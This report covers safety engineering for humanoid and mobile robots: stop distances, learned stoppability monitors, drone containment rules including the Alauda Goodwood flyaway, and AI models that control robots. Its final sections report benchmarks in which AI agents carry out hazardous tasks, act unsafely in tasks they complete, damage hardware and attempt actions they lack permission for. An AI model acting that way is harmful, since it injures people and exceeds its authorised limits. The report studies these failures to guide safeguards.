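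The result shows that the watchdog works and that the robot stops walking when the link goes silent. It provides little evidence about rare failures, because twelve successes in twelve independent trials are compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. All four methods also interrupted the communication from outside. None disabled a sensor, saturated a motor or crashed the balancing software, which are the failures that currently make the robot's reaction impossible to certify.

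The team left several other measurements to a follow-up study: how far the robot travels before stopping at different speeds, how much packet loss the link tolerates, how often the system stops for no reason, and how dependable it is after repeated restarts. The team also tested only one robot, one task and one safety zone, so a G1 carrying a heavier load or working on a slippery floor might behave differently.

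### Calculating the safe distance

A light curtain has to stand far enough from the robot that a person who walks through it cannot arrive before the robot has stopped. ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance as

S = K × T + C

K is the speed at which a person approaches, which the standard sets at 1,600 millimetres a second (5.8 kilometres an hour) for someone walking. T is the time from when the beam is interrupted until the dangerous movement stops. C allows for how far a hand or arm can pass between the beams before the curtain detects it, and equals 8 × (d − 14), where d is the curtain's resolution in millimetres.

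In the Siemens cell, the curtain and the safety controller take up to 61 milliseconds between them. Wireless transmission takes 30 to 39 milliseconds in normal operation, and reception on the robot up to 20. Stopping the robot's body takes between 0.3 and 1 second, so the longest times add up to about 1.1 seconds. If the curtain's resolution is an assumed 30 millimetres, C is 128 millimetres and the distance is

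S = 1,600 × 1.1 + 128 = 1,888 mm, or about 1.89 metres.

The table varies this calculation. Its distances are illustrations, and the robot's walking speed of 0.5 metres a second is also an assumption.

| Case | T | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless link working normally, robot not approaching | 1.1 s | 1.89 m |
| Wireless delay at the watchdog's 192 ms limit, robot not approaching | 1.27 s | 2.16 m |
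| Wireless link working normally, robot walking towards the person | 1.1 s | 2.44 m |
| A machine that stops within 0.3 s of the beam being broken | 0.3 s | 0.61 m |

A careful designer would use the watchdog's limit, because the link can be that slow without triggering a stop. The figure for the approaching robot is slightly too high, because it assumes the robot keeps its full speed for the whole 1.1 seconds. But with both a slow link and an approaching robot, the distance would rise to about 2.8 metres.

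Even 1.89 metres is more than the cell's depth of 1.5 metres, so if the open side is one of the long ones, a curtain along the edge would be too close to the robot wherever the robot stood. Moving the curtain 1.89 metres outwards would take up 5.7 square metres of floor, more than the 4.5 that the cell occupies. The operator could save some of that space by keeping the robot's route away from the open side.

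Ding and colleagues point out that T depends mostly on the robot's uncertified reaction, so nobody can certify a distance calculated from it. A door that stays locked until the robot has come to rest avoids the calculation. The robot could still fall, so staff should go in only when it is seated or hanging from its gantry.

### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that continuously estimates whether a robot could still stop safely. The researchers trained such a monitor for a G1 that picked up an object, carried it and put it down. They recorded the robot's movements, replayed moments from them in a simulator and triggered a stop at each one. A neural network then learned at which moments a stop led to a safe standing posture and at which it led to a fall or collision. If the estimate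 drops below a threshold, the monitor can stop the robot before the situation gets worse.

On five new runs of the real robot, the monitor recognised 94.1 per cent of the unsafe states but raised false alarms on 30.0 per cent of the safe ones. Sun and colleagues defend this caution on the grounds that a missed danger is worse than an unnecessary stop. That is reasonable for a machine that can stop without risk, but a humanoid may fall each time it stops, and Ding and colleagues recommend limiting how often the system triggers a stop.

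The monitor may also have learned more about arm movements than about balance. In most of the unsafe stops in this task, the robot's legs were still and its upper body hit something as it moved into the stopping posture. The warnings therefore clustered around picking up and putting down, and the walking phases appeared safe. In simulation, the share of unsafe states that the monitor recognised fell from 88.8 to 74.7 per cent when the floor had more friction, because the feet gripped and the robot tripped in ways absent from the training data.

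Sun and colleagues also argue that the monitor can satisfy SIL 2, since a stricter threshold raised its accuracy on unsafe states above 99 per cent in simulation. At that setting, however, it misjudged 38 per cent of safe states. The comparison with SIL 2 is also mistaken, because SIL 2 requires a function in continuous use to have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, including failures caused by hardware and software faults. The monitor's accuracy does not measure that rate. A 99 per cent success rate matches SIL 2 for a function needed no more than once a year, such as a rarely used shutdown valve, but this monitor runs continuously. Three of the Siemens engineers who wrote the August study also co-wrote this paper, and in the later work they accept that a monitor trained on data cannot by itself support certification.

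Another monitor handles cases where the robot can no longer stop upright. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned stopping controller with two estimates of whether it will succeed. One predicts the outcome from earlier stops. The other uses the robot's height, tilt and speed to measure how close it is to falling. If both estimates have been favourable for the last five readings (a tenth of a second), the robot tries to stop on its feet. Otherwise it switches its motors to damping, in which they only resist movement, and goes down.

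In a simulated test of 16,161 stops, trying to stay upright would have failed 797 times. The monitor wrongly approved 31 of those attempts and rejected 1,491 others that would have succeeded. Using it would therefore increase the number of falls from 797 to about 2,290, though nearly all of them would be damped. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much gentler a damped fall is, and Long and colleagues describe their damping as a basic stand-in for a proper falling technique. The monitor was less reliable on movements unlike those in its training, where it approved 18.5 per cent of the attempts that would have failed.

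The team also ran 150 trials on a real G1, repeating each of five movements 30 times. The movement that the monitor rated most dangerous failed in 28 of its 30 trials, while the other four failed in six of their 120. Three of those six failures came from the movement with the best rating. The trials do not check the monitor independently, because the team did not record the robot's posture and had to infer each fall from the monitor's own readings.

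### Slower walking and kneeling

A robot is more likely to stop successfully when it walks slowly. In simulations by Long and colleagues that started from recorded human movements, more than 94 per cent of stops succeeded below 2 metres a second, and the robot became unreliable between 2 and 3. Ding and colleagues suggest keeping the walking speed within the range from which the robot can recover its balance. Operators can already limit the speed without new hardware. But up to six stops in a hundred could still end in a fall, and a slow robot may also have one foot in the air when the stop begins. Walking slowly also doesn't change K, the speed of the person. In the illustration above, halving the robot's speed shortens the distance from 2.44 to about 2.16 metres.

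Agility's Digit 5, a humanoid robot unveiled in September 2026, is designed to respond to people nearby before a stop becomes urgent. It kneels when people come close, and Tangermann reports that it can also move aside or stand still. Agility presented the robot as able to work safely close to people, which Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) called a milestone for the industry. Kneeling lowers the height of a fall. If the robot can also hold the posture without power, it is fail-passive while kneeling, and the operator can cut the power safely.

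However, the robot must finish kneeling before a person reaches it. Assuming that detection and kneeling take 2 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second would cover 3.2 metres in that time. The robot would have to detect people while they are still at least that far away, but a person coming round a corner may already be closer. The detection must also be as dependable as a light curtain, which is difficult to show for cameras and AI software.

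Agility has not published the evidence that would settle this. Its chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, said only that the robot uses a few different types of vision-based sensor, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. He described the onboard computer as part of a safety file that the company is still building. Early-access customers are due to receive the robot in the first half of 2027, about a year before the first safety standard for such machines is expected.

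### The standard in preparation

IEEE (2025), the engineering association, identified stability as the critical bottleneck for humanoid standards and the area most urgently needing tests and measures. ISO 25785-1 is meant to supply the missing requirements for industry. The proposal for it, in BSI's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, explains why existing standards fall short. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes balancing robots. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of robots moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites.

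ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, according to ZDNet Korea. Carole Franklin estimates publication in about May 2028, assuming a 36-month schedule, which she called fast for a standard. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier in the working group, counts three years from July 2025, which would mean publication in July 2028. In September 2026 the text was still a committee draft, and ISO's member countries had not yet voted on it. A parallel project to adopt it as a European standard began in January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

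Novanta reports that the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. This would allow both kneeling robots and better balancing software. Each manufacturer would have to prove that its own method works, and Ding and colleagues found that such proof is missing for balancing software.

ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it will not cover streets, shops or homes. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, so a humanoid that someone steers by joystick would fall outside it even in a factory. The first part will not cover the complete installation. ISO plans a separate Part 2 for integrating the robots into a workplace, including the kind of cell that Siemens built.

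## Keeping a mobile robot within a permitted area

An operator usually cannot fence in a robot on a pavement or an open campus. The robot has to stay within its permitted area by measuring its own position, and the operator needs another way to stop it if that fails. Drone operators have the most practice at this, and aviation regulators have written the most detailed rules on it.

### The operational area and its buffer

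The operational area is the space in which a released robot may move. The buffer is the strip around it that allows for position error, delay and stopping distance. Anything the robot must not reach has to be beyond the buffer, because a robot that begins to stop at the boundary will enter the buffer even when every part works as designed.

Operators usually draw the geofence along the edge of the operational area, and the software repeatedly compares the robot's estimated position with this line.

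As an illustration, take a wheeled robot that travels at 2 metres a second. Its position may be wrong by 1 metre, it takes 0.5 seconds to detect the boundary and start braking, and it then brakes evenly for 1 second. The buffer is

B = e + v × t + ½ × v × b

where e is the position error, v the speed, t the delay and b the braking time. The half appears because a robot that brakes evenly travels at half its original speed on average. The result is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 metres. The position is that of a single point on the robot, so the operator must add the distance from that point to the robot's furthest edge.

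The next table changes one assumption at a time. All its figures are illustrations.

| Change | Calculation | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 1 + 1 | 3 m |
| A wet surface doubles the braking time | 1 + 1 + 2 | 4 m |
| The robot travels at 3 m/s and brakes just as hard | 1 + 1.5 + 2.25 | 4.75 m |
| The stop command arrives 2 seconds late | 1 + 5 + 1 | 7 m |
| Nearby buildings raise the position error to 6 m | 6 + 1 + 1 | 8 m |

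A robot that keeps driving after it loses track of its position will eventually cross any buffer. To prevent this, the robot should stop when it has had no reliable position for a set time. If that time is one second, the buffer must grow from 3 metres to 5, because the robot travels 2 metres in that second.

A wrong position is more dangerous than a missing one because the robot may not notice the error. Between tall buildings, a satellite receiver may pick up signals that have bounced off a wall and report a position that is several metres off. The robot can catch some of these errors by checking the satellite position against how far its wheels have rolled or the landmarks its cameras recognise. Many robot lawnmowers avoid the problem by detecting a signal from a wire around the lawn and stopping if the signal disappears.

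Aviation rules add up similar errors. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) defines a drone's total system error to include the accuracy of its position, its deviation from the planned path, map errors and delays. Operators easily overlook map errors, but a geofence drawn on an old map will be in the wrong place however well the robot navigates.

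### Independent stops

A geofence often runs on the same computer as the navigation software and uses the same position estimate, so one fault can disable both. An independent stop works without the robot's main computer or its usual radio link. In a simple design, a separate receiver with its own battery controls a relay (an electrically operated switch) in the motors' power supply.

The designer must decide what happens when the receiver fails. A relay that needs a continuous signal to stay closed will stop the robot if a battery goes flat or a wire breaks. If the relay instead needs a signal to open, the same faults leave the robot running, and the operator may discover them only in an emergency. The first design causes more unnecessary stops, but these usually do little harm to a ground robot. A company that demonstrated a large drone in England in 2019 chose the second design.

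### The Alauda accident at Goodwood

On 4 July 2019 the Australian company Alauda Racing flew its Airspeeder Mk II, an uncrewed 95 kg electric aircraft with four propellers, in front of about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in West Sussex. This account comes from the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) report on the flight, *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021).

About 65 seconds after take-off, the aircraft stopped responding to the pilot. A colleague beside him tried the kill switch, which had no effect. The aircraft climbed for more than four minutes to about 8,000 feet, entering airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. When its battery ran down, it fell into a wheat field 40 metres from occupied houses and 700 metres outside its permitted area. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft hit the ground with about 24,800 joules of energy. A 5 kg object that falls 3 metres can kill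 someone with about 140 joules.

The aircraft had lost its radio link to the pilot. The AAIB could not establish exactly why, partly because the aircraft had no recorder, but thought radio interference or a failure of the onboard electronics was likely. The pilot's transmitter was running at a hundredth of the power used on earlier flights in Australia, on a frequency that UK rules did not permit for airborne use. When the link failed, the flight controller levelled the aircraft and held the last throttle setting, as Alauda had designed it to. The aircraft kept climbing because it had been climbing into a turn at that moment.

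The kill switch had its own battery and radio frequency, but it was poorly built. Its transmitter was a bare circuit board that hung from a laptop by a USB cable, and the colleague had to type a command to use it. The link was one-way, so the crew could not see whether the aircraft was still receiving the signal. They had checked the signal strength of the flight controls around the site, but not of the kill switch.

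The aircraft's kill switch and flight controller shared a box. Alauda had taken it from a second aircraft that had landed hard the day before, and nobody had inspected it in detail. After the crash, investigators found that the relay and a power lead had come off the kill switch's circuit board. When they reattached both parts, the switch worked in every test. The parts may have come off in flight or on impact. Either way, the relay stayed closed unless the kill switch opened it, so the aircraft would keep flying if the kill switch failed.

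The AAIB concluded that it would have been safer to cut the power automatically as soon as the link failed. Alauda had wanted to give the pilot time to regain control and the crew time to move people away. That would be reasonable over a crowd, but the aircraft was supposed to be flying over ground the operator had cleared for a crash.

The buffer was also too small. It was 45 metres wide, and the guests' viewing platform was 30 metres beyond it. Alauda had calculated that an aircraft that lost power while flying 20 metres up at the speed limit of 11 metres a second would hit the ground 22 metres further on. It did not include the time the pilot would need to notice a problem, tell his colleague and wait for him to type the command. To keep the crash inside the buffer, they would have had to do all this in 2.1 seconds.

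The aircraft reached 25 metres a second during the display. At that speed it would travel 50 metres while falling and another 50 during a 2-second reaction time, enough to take it past the platform. Alauda had also drawn the display area on a 2015 aerial image, but the aerodrome had since narrowed the runway by 15 metres.

### What the regulator had accepted

The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK regulator, had issued an exemption for the display the day before. It had not met Alauda's staff or inspected the aircraft, and relied on the company's own safety case. According to the AAIB, the safety case rated a radio failure as improbable and listed, as a protection against a flyaway, a return-to-home function that the aircraft did not have. It also claimed approval by the Australian regulator. When the CAA enquired, the Australian regulator replied that it needed Alauda's permission to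 release information, and the CAA decided to rely on the company's claim. The Australian regulator later told investigators that it had not specifically assessed the aircraft.

Eight days before the accident, CAA staff wrote to Alauda that the flight posed a high risk to the public and that critical recovery systems appeared to be missing. They therefore limited the flight's height, speed and area, but the aircraft had no speed display for the pilot and no equipment to monitor its position. Only the kill switch could stop the aircraft if it left the area, and nobody at the CAA had seen the switch. Two CAA officials came to watch the flight and asked to attend the briefing beforehand. The crew declined because time was short, and the officials joined the guests.

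The AAIB made 15 recommendations, 13 of them to the CAA. The most useful is that the CAA should physically examine any unfamiliar type of drone, and watch a test flight, before authorising it. The AAIB also recommended a radio survey wherever a safety system depends on a radio link, buffers based on current maps and realistic reaction times, and a recorder that shows whether the operator kept to the limits. In two recommendations, it asked the CAA and EASA to adopt design and reliability standards for all drones that can strike with more than 80 joules. A 40 kg delivery robot moving at 2 metres a second has 80 joules of kinetic energy, so a similar threshold for ground robots would cover some machines that look harmless.

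### The Fire Scout that did not turn back

Unlike Alauda's aircraft, the US Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, had a procedure for returning by itself, but it failed on 2 August 2010, when operators lost contact with a Fire Scout during a test flight from southern Maryland. The helicopter flew about 23 miles towards Washington instead of returning to its airfield, and entered the restricted airspace around the capital. The operators then regained control through another ground station and brought it back. The Navy attributed the failure to a software problem.

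A return function needs a working computer, an accurate position and a clear route. A stop needs much less, so a robot that can safely stop should have an independent stop even if it also has a return function. The operator should test the return function by cutting the link at several points in the operational area, because it may fail from some of them.

### Containment in drone regulation

Many drone operators in Europe have to submit a risk assessment before they can fly. They usually use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), from the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of aviation authorities. EASA gives the target as fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, comparable with the risk from crewed aircraft.

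JARUS's *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024) divides the assessment into ten steps. In the first seven, the applicant describes the flight, rates the risks on the ground and in the air, and combines them into a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL) from I to VI. A higher SAIL requires stronger evidence that the drone will stay under control.

Step 8, containment, concerns the adjacent area, the land outside the buffer where a drone might crash after flying away. This area extends from the operational volume, the airspace in which the drone may fly, as far as the drone can travel in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres and a maximum of 35. For a drone with a top speed of 30 metres a second, the distance is 5.4 kilometres.

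The applicant estimates the average population density in the adjacent area and checks for large outdoor crowds within 1 kilometre of the operational volume. The applicant then uses a table to find whether the required robustness of containment is low, medium or high, or whether the flight falls outside the method. Larger drones and denser populations require more robust containment. A higher SAIL reduces the requirement because the drone should lose control less often.

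The UK CAA's *COR* lists four criteria by which regulators judge containment. The drone must stay within the operational volume, its flight must end if it leaves that volume, the operator must define the buffer properly, and the drone must stay within the buffer. The last criterion applies only at medium and high robustness. It includes the single-failure condition: no single failure of the drone, or of an external system supporting it, may take the drone beyond the buffer. The technical requirement is the same at high robustness as at medium, but the operator needs stronger proof.

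The previous version, SORA 2.0, had a stricter form of containment that combined this condition with a limit on the probability of failure. The drone's chance of leaving the operational volume had to be less than one in 10,000 per flight hour. This limit can be looser than a target of one death per million flight hours because most drones that leave the volume should come down in the buffer, and many of the others will hit nobody.

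The single-failure condition is hard to apply when a backup can fail without anyone noticing. Alauda could have argued that its aircraft met the condition, because both the radio link and the kill switch had to fail before it could fly away. But if the kill switch failed unnoticed, losing the link would then be enough to let the aircraft fly away. An assessor therefore has to ask how the crew would learn that a backup had stopped working.

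### How Europe applies the method now

EASA adopted SORA 2.5 in 2025 as an acceptable means of complying with Article 11 of Regulation (EU) 2019/947, which requires the risk assessment. An applicant may propose another method, and EASA has kept SORA 2.0 as an alternative. The UK has its own version, which takes its safety target from JARUS, according to UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*. Under UK CAA's *OSO 5*, containment, the drone's reliability and measures that soften an impact should together ensure that no single failure is expected to be catastrophic.

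The Goodwood flight illustrates what the current method would require, though some of the inputs are estimates. At its stated top speed of 22 metres a second, the aircraft could fly 4 kilometres in three minutes, so the 5-kilometre minimum applies. A circle of that radius covers about 79 square kilometres. It would include Chichester, with 27,000 people, and a nearby public event with 35,000 visitors, an average of nearly 800 people per square kilometre. The aircraft probably measured slightly more than 3 metres diagonally across its blade tips, which puts it in the class of drones up to 8 metres. If the cleared ground and closed airspace gave the flight a SAIL of I or II, it would need high robustness, the strictest level.

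The buffer could also be too small. JARUS lets an applicant begin with a 1-to-1 rule, which makes the buffer as wide as the drone's height above the ground. At a height of 20 metres, the buffer would be 20 metres wide, but Alauda's aircraft would have travelled 22 metres after losing power at the speed limit. Medium and high robustness require a more accurate calculation, which would show the shortfall.

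However, EASA allows authorities to authorise some flights without receiving the operations manual or other evidence. If a drone stays within the pilot's sight and has a SAIL of I or II, the authority may check only the compliance matrix, a table that shows how the applicant meets each requirement. This saves time on small drones over empty fields, but a large drone over cleared ground may also have a low SAIL, even with a town nearby. The required robustness of containment would be a better guide than the SAIL to whether someone should inspect the machine, because it accounts for the people outside the cleared area.

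### What carries over to ground robots

Ground robots are easier to stop than drones. A wheeled robot with brakes that close when the power fails can stop after almost any fault, while a drone that loses power falls. Ground robots therefore mostly avoid the trade-off Alauda faced between stopping at once and trying to regain control, although a walking robot can still fall if it loses power.

Space is a bigger problem, because a robot that needs a 3-metre buffer cannot use a 2-metre pavement beside a road. To make the buffer smaller, the operator has to slow the robot down and replace satellite positioning with a sensor that detects the kerb. A robot travelling at 0.5 metres a second, with a position error of 10 centimetres, a delay of 0.2 seconds and the same braking force as before, needs a buffer of only about 26 centimetres. It can then use a narrow pavement, but a delivery takes four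 times as long.

JARUS gives its lowest ground risk ratings to areas that only people involved in the operation may enter, whereas a pavement robot operates among pedestrians. A buffer around the outside of its operational area does not protect them. Their safety depends on the robot detecting them and moving slowly enough to stop in time. An operator who shows only that the robot stays within its boundary has therefore addressed the risk only to people outside it.

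The adjacent area also needs a different calculation for a ground robot. A robot moving at 2 metres a second travels 360 metres in three minutes, but it could continue for kilometres if nothing blocked its way or stopped its motors. JARUS uses average population density because it assumes that a drone flies away in a random direction. A ground robot, however, follows pavements and ramps, and its operator can find the nearest road, staircase or railway platform in advance. The worst place within reach is therefore a better basis for the assessment than an average, which could understate the danger of one busy road among several quiet streets.

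Satellite signals are usually too weak indoors for accurate positioning, so indoor robots compare camera or laser measurements with a stored map. A robot can mistake one corridor for a similar one, or for the same corridor on another floor. The building's operator can also close doors and put a physical barrier at the top of the stairs, and neither measure depends on the robot's estimate of its position.

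A stopped robot can still be a danger if it blocks a fire exit, a tram line or a road. The operator should mark such places on the map as no-waiting zones and let the robot enter them only when its position and radio link are reliable and the far side is clear. If a minor fault occurs partway across, the robot should finish crossing before it stops. A separate timer should cut the motors in case the robot keeps moving too long. At 1 metre a second, the robot would cross a 7-metre road in 7 seconds, so an 8-second timer would allow the crossing while limiting a runaway to 8 metres plus braking distance. The timer must not delay the independent stop, which a supervisor may need when someone is in the way. Staff and firefighters also need a clearly marked brake release so that they can push a stopped robot aside without waiting for its operator.

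## What changes when a general AI model controls the robot

A geofence limits where a robot goes but not what it does there. If the robot performs a fixed routine, the operator can test every movement beforehand. A robot that follows spoken requests may make movements that nobody has tested, because an AI model generates them in real time.

### From a spoken request to a movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in everyday language and outputs movements for a robot. Developers usually start with a model already trained on text and images from the internet, then train it further on recordings of robots performing tasks.

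When someone asks a robot to pick up a cup, software divides the request into words or parts of words and each camera image into small patches, then converts these pieces, called tokens, into numbers. A chatbot predicts the next token of a text, while a vision-language-action model (VLA) predicts tokens that stand for movement, as Perlo and colleagues explain. RT-2, a VLA that Google presented in 2023, divides the range of each movement, such as the hand's shift to the left or right, into 256 steps and outputs the number of a step. With an assumed range of 20 centimetres, each step is about 0.8 millimetres. Many newer models output a short stretch of continuous motion instead.

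The robot's low-level controller turns this output into motor commands and keeps a walking robot balanced. The cycle then repeats with new camera images until the robot holds the cup.

For tasks that take minutes, developers add a planner, a second model that divides the task into steps. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), by Google DeepMind, gives the example of packing a suitcase for London. With the user's permission, the planner looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, then sends instructions to the VLA, such as to pack the rain jacket. The VLA splits each instruction into actions that last a few seconds, such as taking the jacket from the wardrobe. The planner checks that each step succeeded before sending the next.

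The planner may choose the wrong object, the VLA may move the arm toward the right object through the space where someone is standing, and the low-level controller may fail to keep the robot balanced. A certified stop therefore has to act below both the planner and the VLA, so that it works whatever they output.

### Why a list of tested movements is no longer enough

*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) distinguishes five levels of robot control, from fixed trajectories to a generalist that needs only high-level instructions or a demonstration. At the lowest level, a list of movements fully describes the robot's behavior. If a dancing robot is programmed with 12 moves, its operator can measure the reach of each and place the barrier accordingly.

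A robot controlled by a general model has no fixed list of actions to test. For example, in a kitchen with 20 objects and 10 places to put them, there are 200 ways to move one object and 8 million possible sequences of three moves. Testing each sequence for one minute would take about 15 years, and the results would change if someone moved the table.

The robot may also have skills that do not appear in its own training records. The Gemini Robotics 1.5 team found that Apollo, a humanoid, could perform some tasks for which they had recorded training data only on ALOHA, a two-armed research robot. Users can add skills quickly, too. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a VLA that adapts to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. An operator could therefore change a robot's behaviour in an afternoon and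 leave its risk assessment out of date.

The operator can still test limits that apply to every movement: the robot's maximum reach, speed, force and load, and the tools and substances within its reach. For example, the robot cannot pour bleach if there is none in the room, whatever instructions it receives.

### Physical and semantic safety

Physical safety concerns the robot's movement, such as whether its arm hits someone, while semantic safety concerns what an action means in its setting, such as whether the robot pours bleach into a cup that someone will drink from. A robot can have either kind of safety without the other.

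For example, a parent tells a robot, "Give my daughter a drink." The girl is four and sitting at the kitchen table. On the counter are a carton of juice, a mug of fresh coffee, an empty tumbler and a cup filled with bleach to remove a stain.

| Step | Physical check | Semantic check |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a drink | Can the arm reach the carton without knocking over the coffee? | Is this a drink, and is it suitable for a four-year-old? |
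| Pour it | Will the robot stop before the tumbler overflows? | Has the tumbler held anything harmful? |
| Carry it | Is the robot slow enough to stop before it reaches anyone? | Would a spill reach a socket or a hot pan? |
| Hand it over | Does the hand stop short of the child's face? | Is this the right child, and can she hold the tumbler? |

A robot could pass every physical check while gently handing a girl a cup of bleach. It could also pass the semantic checks by choosing juice, but hit her in the face with the carton. Most physical checks compare a measurement with a limit, which conventional software can do. The semantic checks require the robot to identify what is in the cup and determine how it would affect a child.

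Some dangers depend on both the robot's movement and the object it handles. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues gives the example of a box that is too heavy to lift. Perlo and colleagues describe a humanoid that sets down a full glass of milk on a tilted table. The movement may be smooth and the milk harmless, but the glass will slide off and break. The operator cannot solve the problem by banning dangerous objects in software, because a cleaning robot has good reason to pour bleach into a bucket.

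### Tests with questions and pictures

Google DeepMind has published a series of semantic safety tests named ASIMOV, after the science fiction writer. The first appeared in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (March 2025). A constitution here is a set of rules in ordinary language that developers place before a model's instructions. The researchers amended a constitution automatically, which raised the model's agreement with the benchmark's answers from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. This is a useful improvement, but roughly one answer in five was still wrong.

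*Gemini Robotics* (2025), the accompanying report on the robot models, covers questions about images and about scenarios from real injury reports. The score is the share of yes-or-no answers that match human judgements of safety. This counts a needless refusal and a missed danger as equal errors, though only a missed danger can injure someone. No robot moves in this test either, so it measures whether a model can recognise a danger when asked about it, whereas a robot at work has to notice the danger unprompted.

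Jindal and colleagues address part of this gap in ASIMOV-2.0, which adds video and tests whether a model can tell when to intervene. In July 2026 Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which Parada says measures whether the planner refuses unsafe calls to the VLA, can predict whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. These tests are closer to a robot's actual work, because an unsafe call to the VLA would make the robot move.

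Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, call the new planner Google's safest and report that it halted a humanoid when a person was nearby. That ranking does not show how often the planner fails, and they do not say how many trials the halts came from. The planner resumes work by itself once it judges the area to be clear, but in the Siemens cell a person had to acknowledge the stop first, so one mistaken judgement could not restart the robot.

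The planner's timing is another reason for caution. In a test of locating the moment a key event happens in a video, it reached 91.3 per cent accuracy with an average error of 0.96 seconds. If a robot pours 50 millilitres a second, an error of that size means about 48 millilitres too much or too little. If the liquid is boiling water, spilling the excess could scald someone.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) sets out the planner's intended use and forbids safety-critical uses, including settings where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. This appears to rule out relying on the planner to protect a child in a kitchen, even if it scores well.

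### Tests in simulation and on real robots

Evaluations by other researchers are less reassuring. In SafeAgentBench, researchers gave nine AI agents hazardous tasks in a simulated home. Even the most cautious agent refused only 10 per cent of the tasks, according to *Harnessing Embodied Agents* by Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026).

SafeVLA-Bench, a 2026 benchmark by Fan and colleagues, checks the movements themselves. It applies safety rules, such as a ban on hitting other objects, to the complete record of each simulated run. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), which summarises the results, reports that VLAs and similar models that completed more than 90 per cent of their tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18 to 28 per cent of runs. Fewer than a tenth of the runs failed, so at least 8 to 18 per cent of all runs were both successful and unsafe. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, 38 to 56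 per cent of successful runs broke at least one rule.

Many of the broken rules counted in these figures would injure nobody, but the figures show that a high success rate is poor evidence of safety. A test that records only whether the pot reached the burner would miss a collision on the way.

Safety tests on real robots are scarcer. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes one in which a general AI model directly controlled a robot's gripper. The researchers halted the test after unsafe actions damaged the hardware. This does not establish how often such damage happens, but it shows that the problem also occurs outside simulation. The Gemini Robotics 1.5 team also used real robots, though mainly to measure how well they completed tasks, and ran more than 90 per cent of its test runs during development in simulation. The team found that models ranked in much the same order in simulation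 as on real robots, but a ranking does not show how often any of the models would hurt someone.

Kube and colleagues took a broader approach and judged 324 robot models against 149 criteria for industrial use. They used a language model to help make the 48,276 judgements and checked its output against experts' judgements. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria. The researchers assessed published work and ran no new robot trials, so a model may have abilities that its developers never documented, although an undocumented safety property is of little use to a buyer.

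### Safeguards outside the model

Nobody can yet show that a general model will always choose safely, and attackers might jailbreak it, so operators also need safeguards that do not depend on the model.

The simplest safeguard is a cap on speed and force in the low-level controller or a separate safety controller. An arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms (an assumed figure) carries 2 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre per second and 0.125 joules at 0.25 metres per second. The cap works equally well when the model has misunderstood the request. It doesn't help with the cup of bleach, because that danger doesn't depend on how fast the robot moves.

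Qin and colleagues propose a more elaborate layer of software between the AI agent and the robot. Each skill has a record of its permissions, risk level and required conditions. When the agent requests a skill, the layer first checks whether the robot may use it in that setting. An action filter then allows the request, refuses it, changes it or refers it to a person. For example, it might let a robot pick up an object near people but reduce the force and speed. While the robot moves, a monitor checks for violations and can pause it or start a recovery routine.

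The team tested the layer in 1,000 simulated trials with an arm on a mobile base. In half of the trials, the agent attempted something it had no permission to do. The layer blocked 96.2 per cent of these attempts, while fixed rules blocked 59.5 per cent. Two simpler filters, modelled on earlier designs, also blocked 96.2 per cent, so most of the new layer's advantage comes from the monitor.

In the other trials, a permitted action went wrong partway through, for example because the robot used too much force. The simpler filters detected none of these violations because they only check requests beforehand. The full layer detected 61.3 per cent, and the robot continued unsafely in 22.2 per cent of cases. These figures are weak evidence of how well real sensors would work, because the researchers set the monitor's chance of noticing a violation in advance. It ranged from 30 to 90 per cent depending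 on the setting and averaged 60 per cent, which is why the detection rate was close to 60 per cent.

Detection was worst when a person came close, at 24.8 per cent. The monitor responded to people only when the robot used the settings for shared spaces, which applied in about a quarter of the trials. It probably detected most people in those trials and, by design, did not respond to them in the rest. A real robot with the wrong settings would also fail to respond to a child who wandered in, so operators should keep person detection on everywhere.

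The layer also works poorly with VLAs because, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge, a model that turns images directly into motion makes no separate request that a filter could check. If a planner sends instructions to the VLA, the filter can check each one and could refuse, for example, an instruction to pour bleach into a cup. But if the planner issues the correct instruction, to pour juice, and the VLA picks up the wrong container, the filter will already have approved the instruction. Only a monitor that recognises the container could catch the mistake.

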